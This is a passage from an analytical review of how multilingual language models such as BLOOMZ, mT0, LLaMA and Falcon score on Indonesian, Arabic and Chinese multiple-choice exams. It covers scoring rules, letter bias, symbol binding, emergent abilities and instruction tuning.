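The weak models' gains are less impressive than they look. XGLM at 564M, Falcon at 7B and LLaMA at 7B score within 0.2 points of one another, about five standard errors above chance. Three unrelated models are unlikely to have learned the same small amount about Indonesian school subjects. A more likely cause is some feature of the options, such as right answers that are longer or read more naturally than wrong ones. If so, the practical floor for full-answer scoring is about 27%, and XGLM's rise from 26.8% to 27.6% means little. That rise is also only about one standard error of the difference between two scores.

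Full-answer scoring lowers the strong models' scores, by 6.1 points for mT0 at 13B and 7.5 points for BLOOMZ at 7.1B. Copying may be part of the reason. The options are in the prompt, so a model that has started on one can copy the rest with near certainty, and the length adjustment then averages one informative token with many uninformative ones. Suppose the right answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.40 and 0.95, and a wrong answer has ten, with 0.10 for the first and 0.95 for each of the others. The geometric mean is 0.62 for the right answer and 0.76 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer scores higher even though its first token was only a quarter as likely.

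If full-answer scoring shrinks all differences between models, a smaller jump from chance is not enough to show that the jump is especially sensitive to scoring. The jump would have to shrink by more than the later gains do.

| Range | Gain, first-token | Gain, full-answer | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 1.1B to 1.7B (jump) | 12.0 | 2.1 | 18% |
| BLOOMZ, 1.7B to 7.1B | 3.6 | 2.2 | 61% |
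| mT0, 1.2B to 3.7B (jump) | 13.0 | 6.0 | 46% |
| mT0, 3.7B to 13B | 4.3 | 2.2 | 51% |

BLOOMZ's jump was 2.1 points under full-answer scoring. It would have been about 7 points if about 60% of it had remained, as with BLOOMZ's later gains, so most of the jump seems specific to letters. mT0's jump shrinks by about as much as its later gain, as expected if it mostly reflects something other than letters. The shares for the later gains are rough, because each gain has a standard error of up to 0.8 points. Comparing the two families is also slightly unfair, because mT0's step triples its size while BLOOMZ's adds only about half. The late rises of the English-centric models look more like BLOOMZ's jump, since only about a fifth remains of LLaMA's gain from 33B to 65B and of Falcon's from 7B to 40B.

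### Tying an answer to its letter

First-token scoring requires a model to associate each option with its symbol, a skill that Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) called symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They measured it by consistency, the share of the options' possible orderings in which the model gives its most common answer. A question with four options has 24 orderings. A model that always says A picks each option in 6 of them and scores 25%, while a model that picks the same option in every ordering scores 100%, even if that option is wrong.

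On 100 science questions, GPT-2 and Curie, the smaller of two instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, both scored close to 25% for consistency. Davinci, the larger version, was highly consistent, which suggests that size matters. GPT-3 without further training was only about half as consistent as Codex, the same model further trained on computer code, so training matters too. Robinson and colleagues point out that predicting code requires knowing which name stands for which thing.

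The effect on accuracy was large. With letters, GPT-3 scored 41.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and Codex scored 83.0%. With the best method based on answer texts, they scored 57.4% and 65.6%, which narrowed the gap between them from about 42 points to 8. The text prompts didn't show the options, unlike those for IndoMMLU, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over. But the pattern is the same, with letters raising the scores of models that can link each letter to its answer and lowering the scores of those that can't.

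Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) separated binding from knowledge more cleanly in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. Their Colors task first gives the answer ("Corn is yellow") and then asks for corn's color with four lettered options. All the models they tested could produce the color itself every time, so any mistake with the letters came from the format. They also ran the task on versions of Olmo 7B, an open model, saved at different points in training. Its accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while its scores on harder tests were still poor.

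Olmo's size stayed constant throughout training, so a sudden gain in letter answering doesn't require more parameters. A jump between two model sizes could happen the same way if the larger model made this gain before its training ended and the smaller one didn't. This may have happened between BLOOMZ 1.1B and 1.7B, and running the Colors task on both would test it with little compute. There is no fixed minimum size, since Alibaba's Qwen2.5 handled letters well at 1.5B.

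Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They ran the tuned version of Olmo on a question, then replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from a run in which the right answer had a different letter. Doing this at layer 24 of 32 switched the model's answer. A single attention head, a component that moves information from one part of the text to another, was responsible for the effect, and a few heads in later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter. Because so few parts are involved, it's at least plausible that the skill could appear quickly.

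### Preferring a letter

A model that can't bind symbols still has to give some letter the highest probability. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models, mostly LLaMA, Falcon and their relatives, on English exams. LLaMA at 33B scored 53.1% on MMLU, but 68.2% with every right answer moved to position A and 41.2% with every right answer moved to D. Falcon at 40B ranged from 45.2% to 64.8%. LLaMA 2 at 70B varied less, from 61.5% to 68.6%.

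The preference is mainly for the letter, and less for the option's place in the list. For GPT-3.5, shuffling the letters so that the first option might be labeled C hardly changed the bias, while removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern within a model family. LLaMA models of different sizes favored different letters, even though they were trained on similar data. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the bias persists after supervised fine-tuning, and they attribute it to weak symbol binding.

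Zheng and colleagues model the probability of a letter as a product of two parts:

P(letter) ∝ prior preference for the letter × belief in the option beside it

A steady gain in knowledge could look like a jump in accuracy, as a simple example shows. Suppose a language model's prior is 0.55 for A and 0.15 for each of B, C and D, and knowledge multiplies the right option's weight by k. If the right answer is B, the model picks it only when 0.15k exceeds 0.55, so k must be above about 3.7. The table assumes that each letter is right equally often and that k is the same for every question.

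| k | Accuracy | Average probability of the right letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no knowledge) | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 37% |
| 3 | 25% | 46% |
| 4 | 100% | 52% |

Real questions differ in difficulty, so a real curve would be less abrupt. But a strong preference for one answer letter can hide a lot of partial knowledge.

The preference can be removed by asking each question several times with the options rotated and averaging the results. Zheng and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. It estimates the prior from a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and divides it out of the predictions for the rest. Neither the Indonesian nor the Arabic study made such a correction.

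Another way to avoid the problem is to have the model write out its answer. GPT-3.5 scored 66.7% on MMLU when it wrote out its chosen option and 67.2% when it answered with a letter, and its bias nearly vanished when it wrote the option out. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the option texts, and accuracy usually fell. Because GPT-3.5 lost almost nothing without letters, the open models' loss seems to come from the probability calculation. The 2026 test in which gpt-oss at 120B scored near chance in Arabic also relied on option probabilities alone.

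### What a score near chance can hide

The clearest sign of one-letter answering on ArabicMMLU comes from *Towards Inclusive NLP* (Alshehhi, Sharshar and Guizani, 2025), which tested several models in full and compressed form. With their parameters rounded to 4 bits, two unrelated models, XGLM at 7.5B and the Arabic model AraGPT2 at 1.5B, had identical scores to two decimal places in four of the five subject groups: 31.55% in humanities, 30.54% in social science, 28.24% in Arabic language and 35.17% in the "other" group.

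In the main Arabic results on ArabicMMLU, XGLM at 2.9B and mT0 at 580M both scored exactly 31.2%, with similar scores by subject. Two models with different training can't plausibly have exactly the same knowledge, so both almost certainly gave the same letter to nearly every question, and that letter is the right answer about 31.2% of the time. A model can therefore score more than two points above chance with no knowledge at all. Choosing a different letter nearly every time seems to give about 27%, judging by two weak models that share a different pattern of scores by subject when the options have Arabic letters. Differences between roughly 27% and 31% on this exam can come entirely from which letter a model chooses most often.

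The pruning results show how misleading this can be. Pruning zeroes out the parameters that are already closest to zero, so the model takes less compute to run. Alshehhi and colleagues pruned the 560M-parameter BLOOMZ model by several different amounts.

| BLOOMZ 560M | Arabic | English | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27.0 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| 20% pruned | 26.4 | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| 40% pruned | 31.1 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
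| 80% pruned | 29.4 | 23.0 | 25.3 |

Pruning 40% of the model's parameters raised its Arabic score by 4.1 points, about eight standard errors, which is too much to be sampling error. It can't have taught the model any Arabic, but it could have changed which answer letter the model favors, which would explain the gain. On the English and Kannada exams, pruning lowered the scores slightly.

The same caution applies to one of the study's recommendations. Alshehhi and colleagues report that BLOOMZ 7.1B, with 80% of its parameters pruned, does at least as well in Arabic as intact models of 1B to 2B, and conclude that compressing a strong large model is generally better than using a small one. But the pruned model scored 30.6% and the small models it was compared with, XGLM 1.7B and AraGPT2 1.5B, scored about 31%, so scores like these give no basis for choosing between the models.

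The test set-up also affects scores that are well above chance. The intact 7.1B BLOOMZ scored 41.7% in this study and 47.8% in the original one, on the same exam and with the same general scoring rule.

### Changing the letters, the prompt and the examples

Koto and colleagues compared four prompt settings on ArabicMMLU, and the results show how much the option letters matter. Arabic exams sometimes use Arabic letters, so both scripts are realistic. Each column heading gives the language of the instructions, then the script of the option letters.

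| Model | English, Latin | Arabic, Latin | English, Arabic | Arabic, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 28.4 | 28.6 | 29.9 | 29.7 |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 37.7 | 38.2 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 43.7 | 44.3 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 47.8 | 47.4 | 38.8 | 38.0 |
| mT0 1.2B | 32.0 | 30.7 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| mT0 3.7B | 41.4 | 42.1 | 39.0 | 40.5 |
| mT0 13B | 44.5 | 43.8 | 40.2 | 41.7 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 36.1 | 34.9 | 32.3 | 32.8 |
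| Jais-chat 30B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 59.9 |

Changing the letters that label the options lowers the score of BLOOMZ at 7.1B by about nine points, even though the model has learned the same facts. Changing the language of the instructions moves its score by less than a point. Jais-chat, which was built for Arabic, loses only about two points when the letters change. Some models have a similar problem with unusual symbols in English. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labeled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers favored A to D, which weren't in the prompt, and the model switched to the correct letters only near its final layers.

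With Arabic letters, BLOOMZ at 3B scores higher than BLOOMZ at 7.1B. So the rule that the larger model in a family scores higher once past the jump from chance holds for Latin letters but not in general.

The jump also changes with the script of the answer letters. From 1.1B to 1.7B, BLOOMZ gains more than nine points with Latin letters. With Arabic letters it gains only three or four, then another six or seven from 1.7B to 3B, so the rise is more spread out. mT0 jumps by 9 to 14 points in all four settings, and its larger jumps with Arabic letters mostly reflect a lower starting score. As in the Indonesian results, BLOOMZ's jump depends heavily on the answer format, much more than mT0's does.

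Solved examples in the prompt help base models but hurt instruction-tuned ones. On IndoMMLU, Koto and colleagues gave the four best open models up to three examples. The base models, Falcon and LLaMA, improved, while the instruction-tuned BLOOMZ and mT0 got worse. On ArabicMMLU, the base versions of Jais and AceGPT, another Arabic-centric model, gained 2 to 10 points, while BLOOMZ and Jais-chat lost accuracy.

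This makes sense if examples mainly show the model what kind of answer to give. Robinson and colleagues found that examples made models more consistent when the answer options were reordered, and GPT-3 benefited especially. A tuned model may already have learned the format, and Koto and colleagues suggest that a prompt with examples is unnatural for it. The main zero-shot tables therefore show a larger lead for BLOOMZ over Falcon and LLaMA than they would if each model had the prompt that suits it best. But examples can also change a model's bias toward certain letters without removing it. LLaMA at 33B avoided the letter C without examples and favored it with five.

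### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is a similar jump on MMLU. GPT-3 and two DeepMind families, Gopher and Chinchilla, did no better than guessing at around 10B parameters or below, and clearly better at 70B to 280B. Wei and colleagues suggested that answering knowledge questions across many subjects might require passing that threshold.

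BLOOMZ scored above chance at 1.7B parameters in Indonesian and Arabic, so no such threshold exists for exams in general. This doesn't refute Wei and colleagues, who also say that the scale at which an ability emerges can fall with better training data. But if the threshold can move by a factor of 40 or more, we can learn little about the task from it.

In the main reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that sudden abilities result from the researcher's choice of metric. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.50 to 0.80 to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Counting correct digits would show gradual progress. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On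 six of their tasks, the probability of the right answer improved with model size even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered the choice of metric an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

Exams answered by letter are tasks of that kind, so the arithmetic of long answers doesn't apply to BLOOMZ's jump. A letter preference can also produce the same illusion, as the invented example above shows. BLOOMZ's jump nearly disappears under full-answer scoring, which broadly supports the view of Schaeffer and his coauthors. But full-answer accuracy still counts each question as right or wrong, so this isn't quite the test they had in mind. A better test would track the probability of the right option across model sizes, which the published IndoMMLU accuracies don't allow. mT0 is a harder case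 for their view, because its jump remains under every change of scoring and prompt in these tables.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates models on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam collection, with two continuous metrics. These are the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. Both stayed flat until the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level, then improved. Accuracy began to rise at the same level of loss.

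This is good evidence that the jump from chance isn't only an effect of right-or-wrong marking, but weaker evidence of a sudden gain in knowledge. If the answer is a letter, its probability also depends on symbol binding, the skill of matching letters to answer options, which Olmo acquired abruptly during training. A continuous metric would then also show a real, abrupt change, but in symbol binding rather than knowledge.

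The same Stanford group and other researchers later studied why exam scores are so hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options too. A larger model may give the right answer a higher probability, but it still loses the point if the probability of a wrong answer rises even more. This fits the slow full-answer gains of XGLM and LLaMA. Better prediction of Indonesian text would make all the options more probable, but the score depends only on the differences between them.

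Luck in training may also contribute. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition with different random seeds. Their results fell into clusters rather than spreading evenly, even under a continuous metric, so chance can decide whether a run near a threshold succeeds. Koto and colleagues tested one BLOOMZ model of each size. Another run at 1.1B might have learned to use letters, or another at 1.7B might have failed to, so the exact model size at which the jump appears deserves little weight.

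*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval problem that a model can't solve without enough layers, whatever the metric, and offers it as a strong counterargument to the mirage view. But a minimum number of layers probably doesn't explain BLOOMZ's jump from chance, because its 1.1B and 1.7B models both have 24 layers, and XGLM at 2.9B has 48 layers and still scores at chance.

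The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. On these exams, the mirage view, which holds that sudden jumps come from how answers are scored, explains BLOOMZ's results better than mT0's.

### Do such abilities stay within a language?

Koto and colleagues suggested that emergent abilities stay mostly within the training language and its close relatives. They based this on LLaMA's low Indonesian scores and on the results of Bactrian-X 13B, which had extra training that included Indonesian instructions and scored five points higher than LLaMA at the same size.

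The English scores give this some support. LLaMA 33B scored 53.1% on MMLU in tests by Zheng and colleagues, compared with 26.5% on IndoMMLU. Both tests had the model answer with letters and gave it no examples. The exams differ in content and difficulty, but the model could clearly answer with letters in English, and that ability gave it almost no help in Indonesian.

Bactrian-X's five-point advantage at 13B under letter scoring shrinks to 0.4 points under full-answer scoring, and at 7B it has almost no advantage under either rule, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The instructions seem to have mostly taught the 13B model how to answer in Indonesian by letter.

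XGLM shouldn't count as evidence for the suggestion either, because it also does poorly in English. About a third of its training text was English, yet Alshehhi and colleagues measured only 22.9% at 1.7B and 23.3% at 7.5B on the English MMLU. Their set-up produced low scores for base models, with LLaMA 2 at 13B reaching only 30.6%, but XGLM's results can't show that abilities stay within a language when it fails even in the one it was trained on most.

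The suggestion fails as a strict rule, because LLaMA did improve in Indonesian at 65B, and part of that gain remains under full-answer scoring. Wei and colleagues also list question answering in Persian, which is only distantly related to English, among the abilities that appeared in large models trained mostly on English. The scores better fit a weaker claim, that an ability a model has in its main language can carry over to others, but this may take a much larger model for a language with little training text.

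## Do the same models behave alike on exams in Chinese and other languages?

The models behave alike only in part. On Chinese exams, as on Indonesian and Arabic ones, a small model trained on plenty of text in the language can match or beat an English-centric model ten times its size. Solved examples in the prompt again help open base models and hurt open instruction-tuned ones. But scores rise less steadily with model size. In a test of BLOOMZ models from 560M to 176B parameters, with fifty options per question, the largest model often scored below much smaller ones. Most of this irregularity seems to come from the test format rather than the models' knowledge.

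### Chinese exams with four options

In *C-EVAL* (2023), Huang, Bai and colleagues collected 13,948 questions in 52 subjects, from middle school up to the licensing exams for doctors and lawyers. Every question has four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. They drew mainly on mock exams and small local ones, mostly stored as PDF or Word files, and avoided national exam papers, which circulate widely online, to lower the risk that models had trained on the questions. They also keep the answers to the 12,342 test questions private, unlike the makers of the Indonesian and Arabic exams, and developers submit their models' predictions to get a score.

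The scoring rule differs from both rules used in the Indonesian study. The model writes a reply, and a program extracts the option letter from it. The table gives the open models' average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Size | Main languages | Instruction-tuned | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-MT | 176B | 46 languages | yes | 44.3 | 39.0 |
| GLM-130B | 130B | Chinese, English | yes | 44.0 | 40.3 |
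| ChatGLM-6B | 6B | Chinese, English | yes | 38.9 | 34.5 |
| LLaMA 1 | 65B | English | no | 34.7 | 38.8 |
| MOSS | 16B | Chinese, English | yes | 33.1 | 31.1 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 13B | English, then Chinese | yes | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 13B | English, then Chinese | no | 29.6 | 33.3 |

BLOOMZ-MT is a version of BLOOMZ whose tuning data included instructions machine-translated from English into other languages. Chinese-LLaMA is LLaMA trained further to predict Chinese text, a step called continued pretraining. Chinese-Alpaca is Chinese-LLaMA with instruction tuning.

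ChatGLM-6B beats LLaMA 65B by 4.2 points with no examples in the prompt and loses by 4.3 points with five. If each model gets the prompt that suits it better, they nearly tie, at 38.9% and 38.8%. That is still remarkable because ChatGLM-6B has less than a tenth as many parameters, but a study that used only one of the prompts would have reported a clear winner.

All five instruction-tuned models in the table lost accuracy when the prompt included examples, while both base models gained. Koto and colleagues saw the same pattern in Indonesian. But the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also instruction-tuned, gained 2 to 5 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that the developers of the open models left solved examples out of the tuning data, so tuning made the models better at answering questions without examples but worse at learning from examples. If so, the loss comes from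 the data used to tune these models rather than from instruction tuning in general.

BLOOMZ-MT's lead over LLaMA also depends on the prompt. The lead is 9.6 points without examples, but 5.5 when each model gets its better prompt. With those better prompts, BLOOMZ-MT leads by 11.6 points in the humanities and 7.4 in social science, but by only 1.3 in science, engineering and mathematics.

Size made almost no difference among the open models on the hardest subjects. On eight subjects in advanced mathematics, physics and chemistry, ChatGLM-6B scored 29.2% without examples, LLaMA 65B 29.8% and BLOOMZ-MT 30.8%, while GPT-4 scored 53.3%. Asking the open models to reason step by step before answering didn't help. LLaMA 65B fell from 38.8% to 30.3% on the whole exam, and BLOOMZ-MT failed to produce usable reasoning so often that Huang and colleagues left it out of that test.

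C-Eval doesn't test a proper range of sizes from any model family. The closest comparison is between ChatGLM-6B and GLM-130B, which has nearly 22 times the parameters and scores 5.1 points higher, or about 1.1 points per doubling. Those two models also differ in training, so the figure is only suggestive. A larger English-centric model can beat a smaller one trained on more Chinese. LLaMA 65B scores about five points higher than Chinese-LLaMA 13B under both prompts.

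### Ranking fifty options

Small models tend to score near chance on four-option exams, and different studies then rank them in contradictory orders. In *Xiezhi*, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate them with a harder format. Their collection has 249,587 questions in 516 disciplines. About 170,000 come from Chinese exams, ranging from elementary school to graduate entrance. A program generated the other 80,000 or so by blanking out keywords in sentences from academic survey articles.

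The tests used two smaller sets that leave out sensitive and strongly China-specific questions. Both were translated into English. The Specialty set has 14,041 questions that need one field of knowledge, and the Interdiscipline set has 10,746 that need several. Each question has the right answer, three plausible wrong ones and 46 options drawn at random from unrelated questions. One question asks what the number of electrons in an atom equals, with options including protons, neutrons, hot springs and typewriters.

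The score isn't accuracy. For each open model, Gu and colleagues ranked all fifty options by the probability the model gave them, and took the reciprocal of the right answer's rank. A right answer in first place earns 1, in second place 0.5 and in tenth place 0.1. The average over N questions is the mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N)

A random ranking has an expected score of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50)/50, or about 0.09.

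A more useful baseline is a model with no subject knowledge that can still rule out irrelevant options, such as typewriters in a physics question. It would rank the four serious options first, in random order, and score (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.52, on average. No open model in the study reached that score on any exam, and GPT-4 reached it only on the Interdiscipline set when given three solved examples. A model that always ranked the right answer in its top four would score at least 0.25, so a lower score means that it sometimes ranked irrelevant options above the right answer. Nearly all the open models scored below 0.25. The format therefore mostly measures how well a model handles a list of fifty options, and only secondarily its subject knowledge.

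### The 176B BLOOMZ

Gu and colleagues put MMLU, C-Eval and M3KE into the same format. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks for prompts without solved examples, and the Xiezhi results are for its Specialty set. Random guessing scores 0.09 on every test.

| Model | Size | MMLU (English) | C-Eval (Chinese) | Xiezhi in Chinese | Xiezhi in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 560M | 0.111 | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.113 |
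| | 1.1B | 0.131 | 0.107 | 0.138 | 0.130 |
| | 1.7B | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.165 | 0.133 |
| | 3B | 0.139 | 0.168 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| | 7.1B | 0.167 | 0.074 | 0.154 | 0.176 |
| | 176B | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.185 | 0.069 |
| BLOOMZ-MT | 7.1B | 0.189 | 0.077 | 0.163 | 0.180 |
| | 176B | 0.266 | 0.204 | 0.253 | 0.379 |

BLOOMZ improves on Xiezhi in both languages with each increase in size up to 3B. In Chinese the gains are similar, including the one from 1.1B to 1.7B, where the same models jumped by 12 points in Indonesian. This is further evidence that the jump depends on the answer format. Beyond 3B, larger models no longer consistently score higher. Sampling error can't explain this, since the standard error of a score near chance on 14,041 questions is only about 0.001.

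The 176B model fails almost only in English. Gu and colleagues tested it nine times in English and ten times in Chinese, including runs with one and three solved examples. It scored below chance and below every smaller BLOOMZ model in all nine English runs, but below the 7.1B model in only two of the Chinese runs. BLOOM had more training text in English than in any other language, and Xiezhi's English and Chinese versions contain the same questions, so a lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause.

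A model can score that far below chance only if it systematically prefers wrong options. In the examples printed in *Xiezhi*, the four serious options come first, numbered 1 to 4, and the solved examples give the answer as a number. If the test questions follow the same order, a model that ranked the options from 1 to 50 would score 0.52, and one that ranked them from 50 to 1 would score 0.02. A preference for some numbers, or for some kinds of option text, could therefore outweigh every other influence on the score.

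The 176B model's instability fits this account. Its score on Xiezhi in Chinese falls from 0.185 to 0.133 with one solved example, but rises to 0.277 with three, above BLOOMZ-MT's 0.212, also with three.

Gu and colleagues suggest a different cause, that models of different sizes suit different amounts of training data. The 176B BLOOM trained on unusually little text for its size, about 2 tokens per parameter compared with 48 for the 7.1B model. That may well have held it back. But BLOOMZ-MT starts from the same 176B base model and scores more than five times as high on Xiezhi in English, so the problem arose after pretraining or in the test itself.

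The translated instructions don't seem to fully explain BLOOMZ-MT's lead either. At 7.1B they make almost no difference, with the two models scoring 0.180 and 0.176 in English. A third 176B version, BLOOMZ-P3, was tuned only on English instructions and scored 0.139 in English, double the ordinary BLOOMZ's score but far below BLOOMZ-MT's. With only one model of each kind, it's impossible to tell whether the differences come from the tuning data or from chance in a single training run.

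BLOOMZ-MT is better for comparing sizes because neither of its two versions breaks down in one language. The 176B version beat the 7.1B version in 17 of the 19 combinations of exam and number of examples, so a larger BLOOM model usually did better on these exams.

### LLaMA and Falcon with fifty options

The four LLaMA 1 models show no trend with size on Xiezhi in Chinese, scoring 0.152, 0.133, 0.140 and 0.142 from smallest to largest. Falcon 40B scores below Falcon 7B on both Xiezhi sets, in both languages, with any number of examples. This seems to contradict the Indonesian and Arabic results, in which the largest LLaMA and Falcon models did better than the smallest.

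The English scores show why these results should not be taken at face value: the models could answer many of the questions, but the fifty-option ranking obscured this. LLaMA 33B scores 0.076 on MMLU in this format, which is below chance, although it answered 53.1% of MMLU correctly when Zheng and colleagues tested it with four lettered options. Falcon 40B scores even lower, at 0.038.

The test format also changes how models rank in Chinese. ChatGLM-6B beat LLaMA 65B on C-Eval in the ordinary zero-shot test. When questions have fifty options, LLaMA 65B ranks ninth among all the models and ChatGLM-6B isn't in the top ten.

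Two other findings in *Xiezhi* have similar problems. BLOOMZ-MT beats GPT-3.5 overall without examples, by 0.337 to 0.267, but Gu and colleagues had to ask GPT-3.5 to write out its ranking because they couldn't rank its options by probability. With three examples, GPT-3.5 is ahead on every exam. Gu and colleagues also conclude that the best models outperform average human practitioners in fields such as engineering and medicine. However, the human figures are average exam marks, while the models get half a mark for ranking the right answer second and have forty-six extra options to reject.

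### Official exams in nine languages, and a model built for Arabic

Zhang, Aljunied and colleagues (2023) cover more languages in *M3Exam* but say less about model size. They gathered 12,317 questions from official exams at three school levels, in nine languages including Javanese and Swahili. About 23% need an image, which leaves roughly 9,500 for text-only models. They tested leading models of the time and found that even GPT-4 struggled with multilingual text, especially in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

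So GPT-4 was the strongest model overall but wasn't equally good in every language. The size of the gaps is harder to interpret, because the exams were written locally and differ in difficulty. The possible effects of script and amount of text are also hard to separate. Javanese is now normally written in Latin letters and has little digital text, while Chinese uses a different script and has a great deal of text.

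In *Jais and Jais-chat*, Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained a 13B model on 395 billion tokens, including 116 billion of Arabic, some of it repeated. On Arabic tests of knowledge and reasoning, it beat the existing open Arabic and multilingual models by a sizable margin. The largest mT0 also has 13B parameters, so a difference in size can't explain that result. This agrees with the ArabicMMLU scores, where model family mattered more than parameter count.

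### Chinese exams since 2023

Open models have since come close to a perfect score on C-Eval. LLM Reference's *C-Eval*, a leaderboard page, ranked 19 models in November 2026, with scores from 42.8% to 92.8%. The top score belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open model from January 2025. Corrected for guessing, its score is about 90%, compared with 26% for BLOOMZ-MT, which scored 44.3% before the correction. BLOOMZ-MT was the highest-scoring open model that Huang and colleagues tested, and it would now be near the bottom of the list.

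Total size doesn't fully explain the change. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671B parameters but uses only 37B for each token, about a fifth as many as BLOOMZ-MT uses. DeepSeek also trained it to reason at length before answering, which didn't help the open models of 2023 on this exam. Its score still leads almost two years later, probably because developers have largely stopped reporting C-Eval results now that scores are too high to distinguish the best models.

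### The exams side by side

The table covers the model families from 2022 to 2024. The prompts contained no solved examples unless noted. "Irregular" means scores both rise and fall along the series.

| Exam | BLOOMZ | mT0 | LLaMA | Falcon | Smaller multilingual model beats larger English-centric one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndoMMLU | rises from 1.1B | rises, mainly from 1.2B | rises, mainly at 65B | rises | yes, BLOOMZ 1.7B over Falcon 40B |
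| ArabicMMLU, Latin letters | rises from 1.1B | rises | rises (LLaMA 2) | rises | yes, BLOOMZ 1.7B over Falcon 40B |
| C-Eval, four options | one size | – | one size | – | ChatGLM-6B (bilingual) over LLaMA 65B, but not with five examples |
| Xiezhi in Chinese, fifty options | rises to 3B, then irregular | – | irregular | falls | yes, BLOOMZ 3B over LLaMA 65B |
| Xiezhi in English, fifty options | rises to 3B, then falls | – | irregular | falls | yes, BLOOMZ 3B over LLaMA 65B |
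| MMLU, fifty options | irregular | – | irregular | falls | yes, BLOOMZ 7.1B over LLaMA 65B |

Given the last two rows, BLOOMZ's win on Xiezhi in Chinese (the fourth row) can't count as evidence that training on Chinese text helps. BLOOMZ at 3B beats LLaMA 65B even in English, where LLaMA had far more training text. Instruction tuning may explain both wins, since BLOOMZ has it and LLaMA doesn't. The C-Eval result is better evidence, but it also doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of language, because ChatGLM-6B is tuned and LLaMA 65B is not.

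## What does instruction tuning add, and to which models?

On the Arabic exams, instruction tuning added 6 to 23 points to models trained on a lot of Arabic, and nothing to English-centric models. Much of the gain probably comes from practice at answering multiple-choice questions, because tuning uses too little text to teach many new facts. The amount of tuning varies so much between BLOOMZ sizes that it may explain part of the jump from chance accuracy.

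### How Muennighoff's team made BLOOMZ and mT0

Muennighoff and colleagues started from P3, a collection of English datasets rewritten as instructions. A template turns each entry, such as a pair of sentences labeled as paraphrases, into a question with a written answer. They added 30 multilingual datasets and new kinds of tasks, including translation and programming, and called the result xP3. It covers the same 46 languages as BLOOM's pretraining text, plus code, in roughly similar proportions. English makes up 39% of xP3, compared with 30% of the pretraining text.

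The instructions in xP3 are in English even when the data is not. For example, the model gets two Spanish sentences and an English question asking whether one paraphrases the other, and the right answer is "Yes". In a variant called xP3mt, the question is machine-translated into Spanish and the right answer is "Sí". xP3mt has instructions in 20 languages, including Arabic and Indonesian, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for xP3*. BLOOMZ and mT0 were tuned on xP3, and BLOOMZ-MT and mT0-MT were tuned on xP3mt.

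Tuning on English instructions made BLOOMZ noticeably better at following instructions in English than in other languages. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the 176B model scored 53.0% with English instructions and 40.4% with instructions human-translated into the test language. BLOOMZ-MT, whose tuning included translated instructions, scored 49.0% and 43.9%, so the gap narrowed partly because the English score fell. The language of the instructions seems to matter less on exams. The 7.1B BLOOMZ scored almost the same on ArabicMMLU with Arabic instructions as with English ones.

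During tuning, the loss (the model's prediction error) counts only the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues also divided each token's loss by the length of the answer it belongs to:

loss(answer) = (1/n) × [loss(token 1) + loss(token 2) + … + loss(token n)]

The division gives a 200-token summary the same weight as a one-token answer, rather than 200 times as much. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on the team's language-understanding tasks by 10%. The weighting suits exams, where the answer is a single letter.

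Instruction tuning suits long answers less well. Most answers in xP3 are short, and the tuned models learned to write short answers. BLOOMZ's solutions to programming problems averaged 144 characters, compared with 247 for the base model. A 7.1B model tuned for the full 13 billion tokens scored zero at translating long documents because its translations averaged only 122 characters. Forcing it to write at least 768 tokens raised the score to 9 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. This problem doesn't show up in multiple-choice exam scores.

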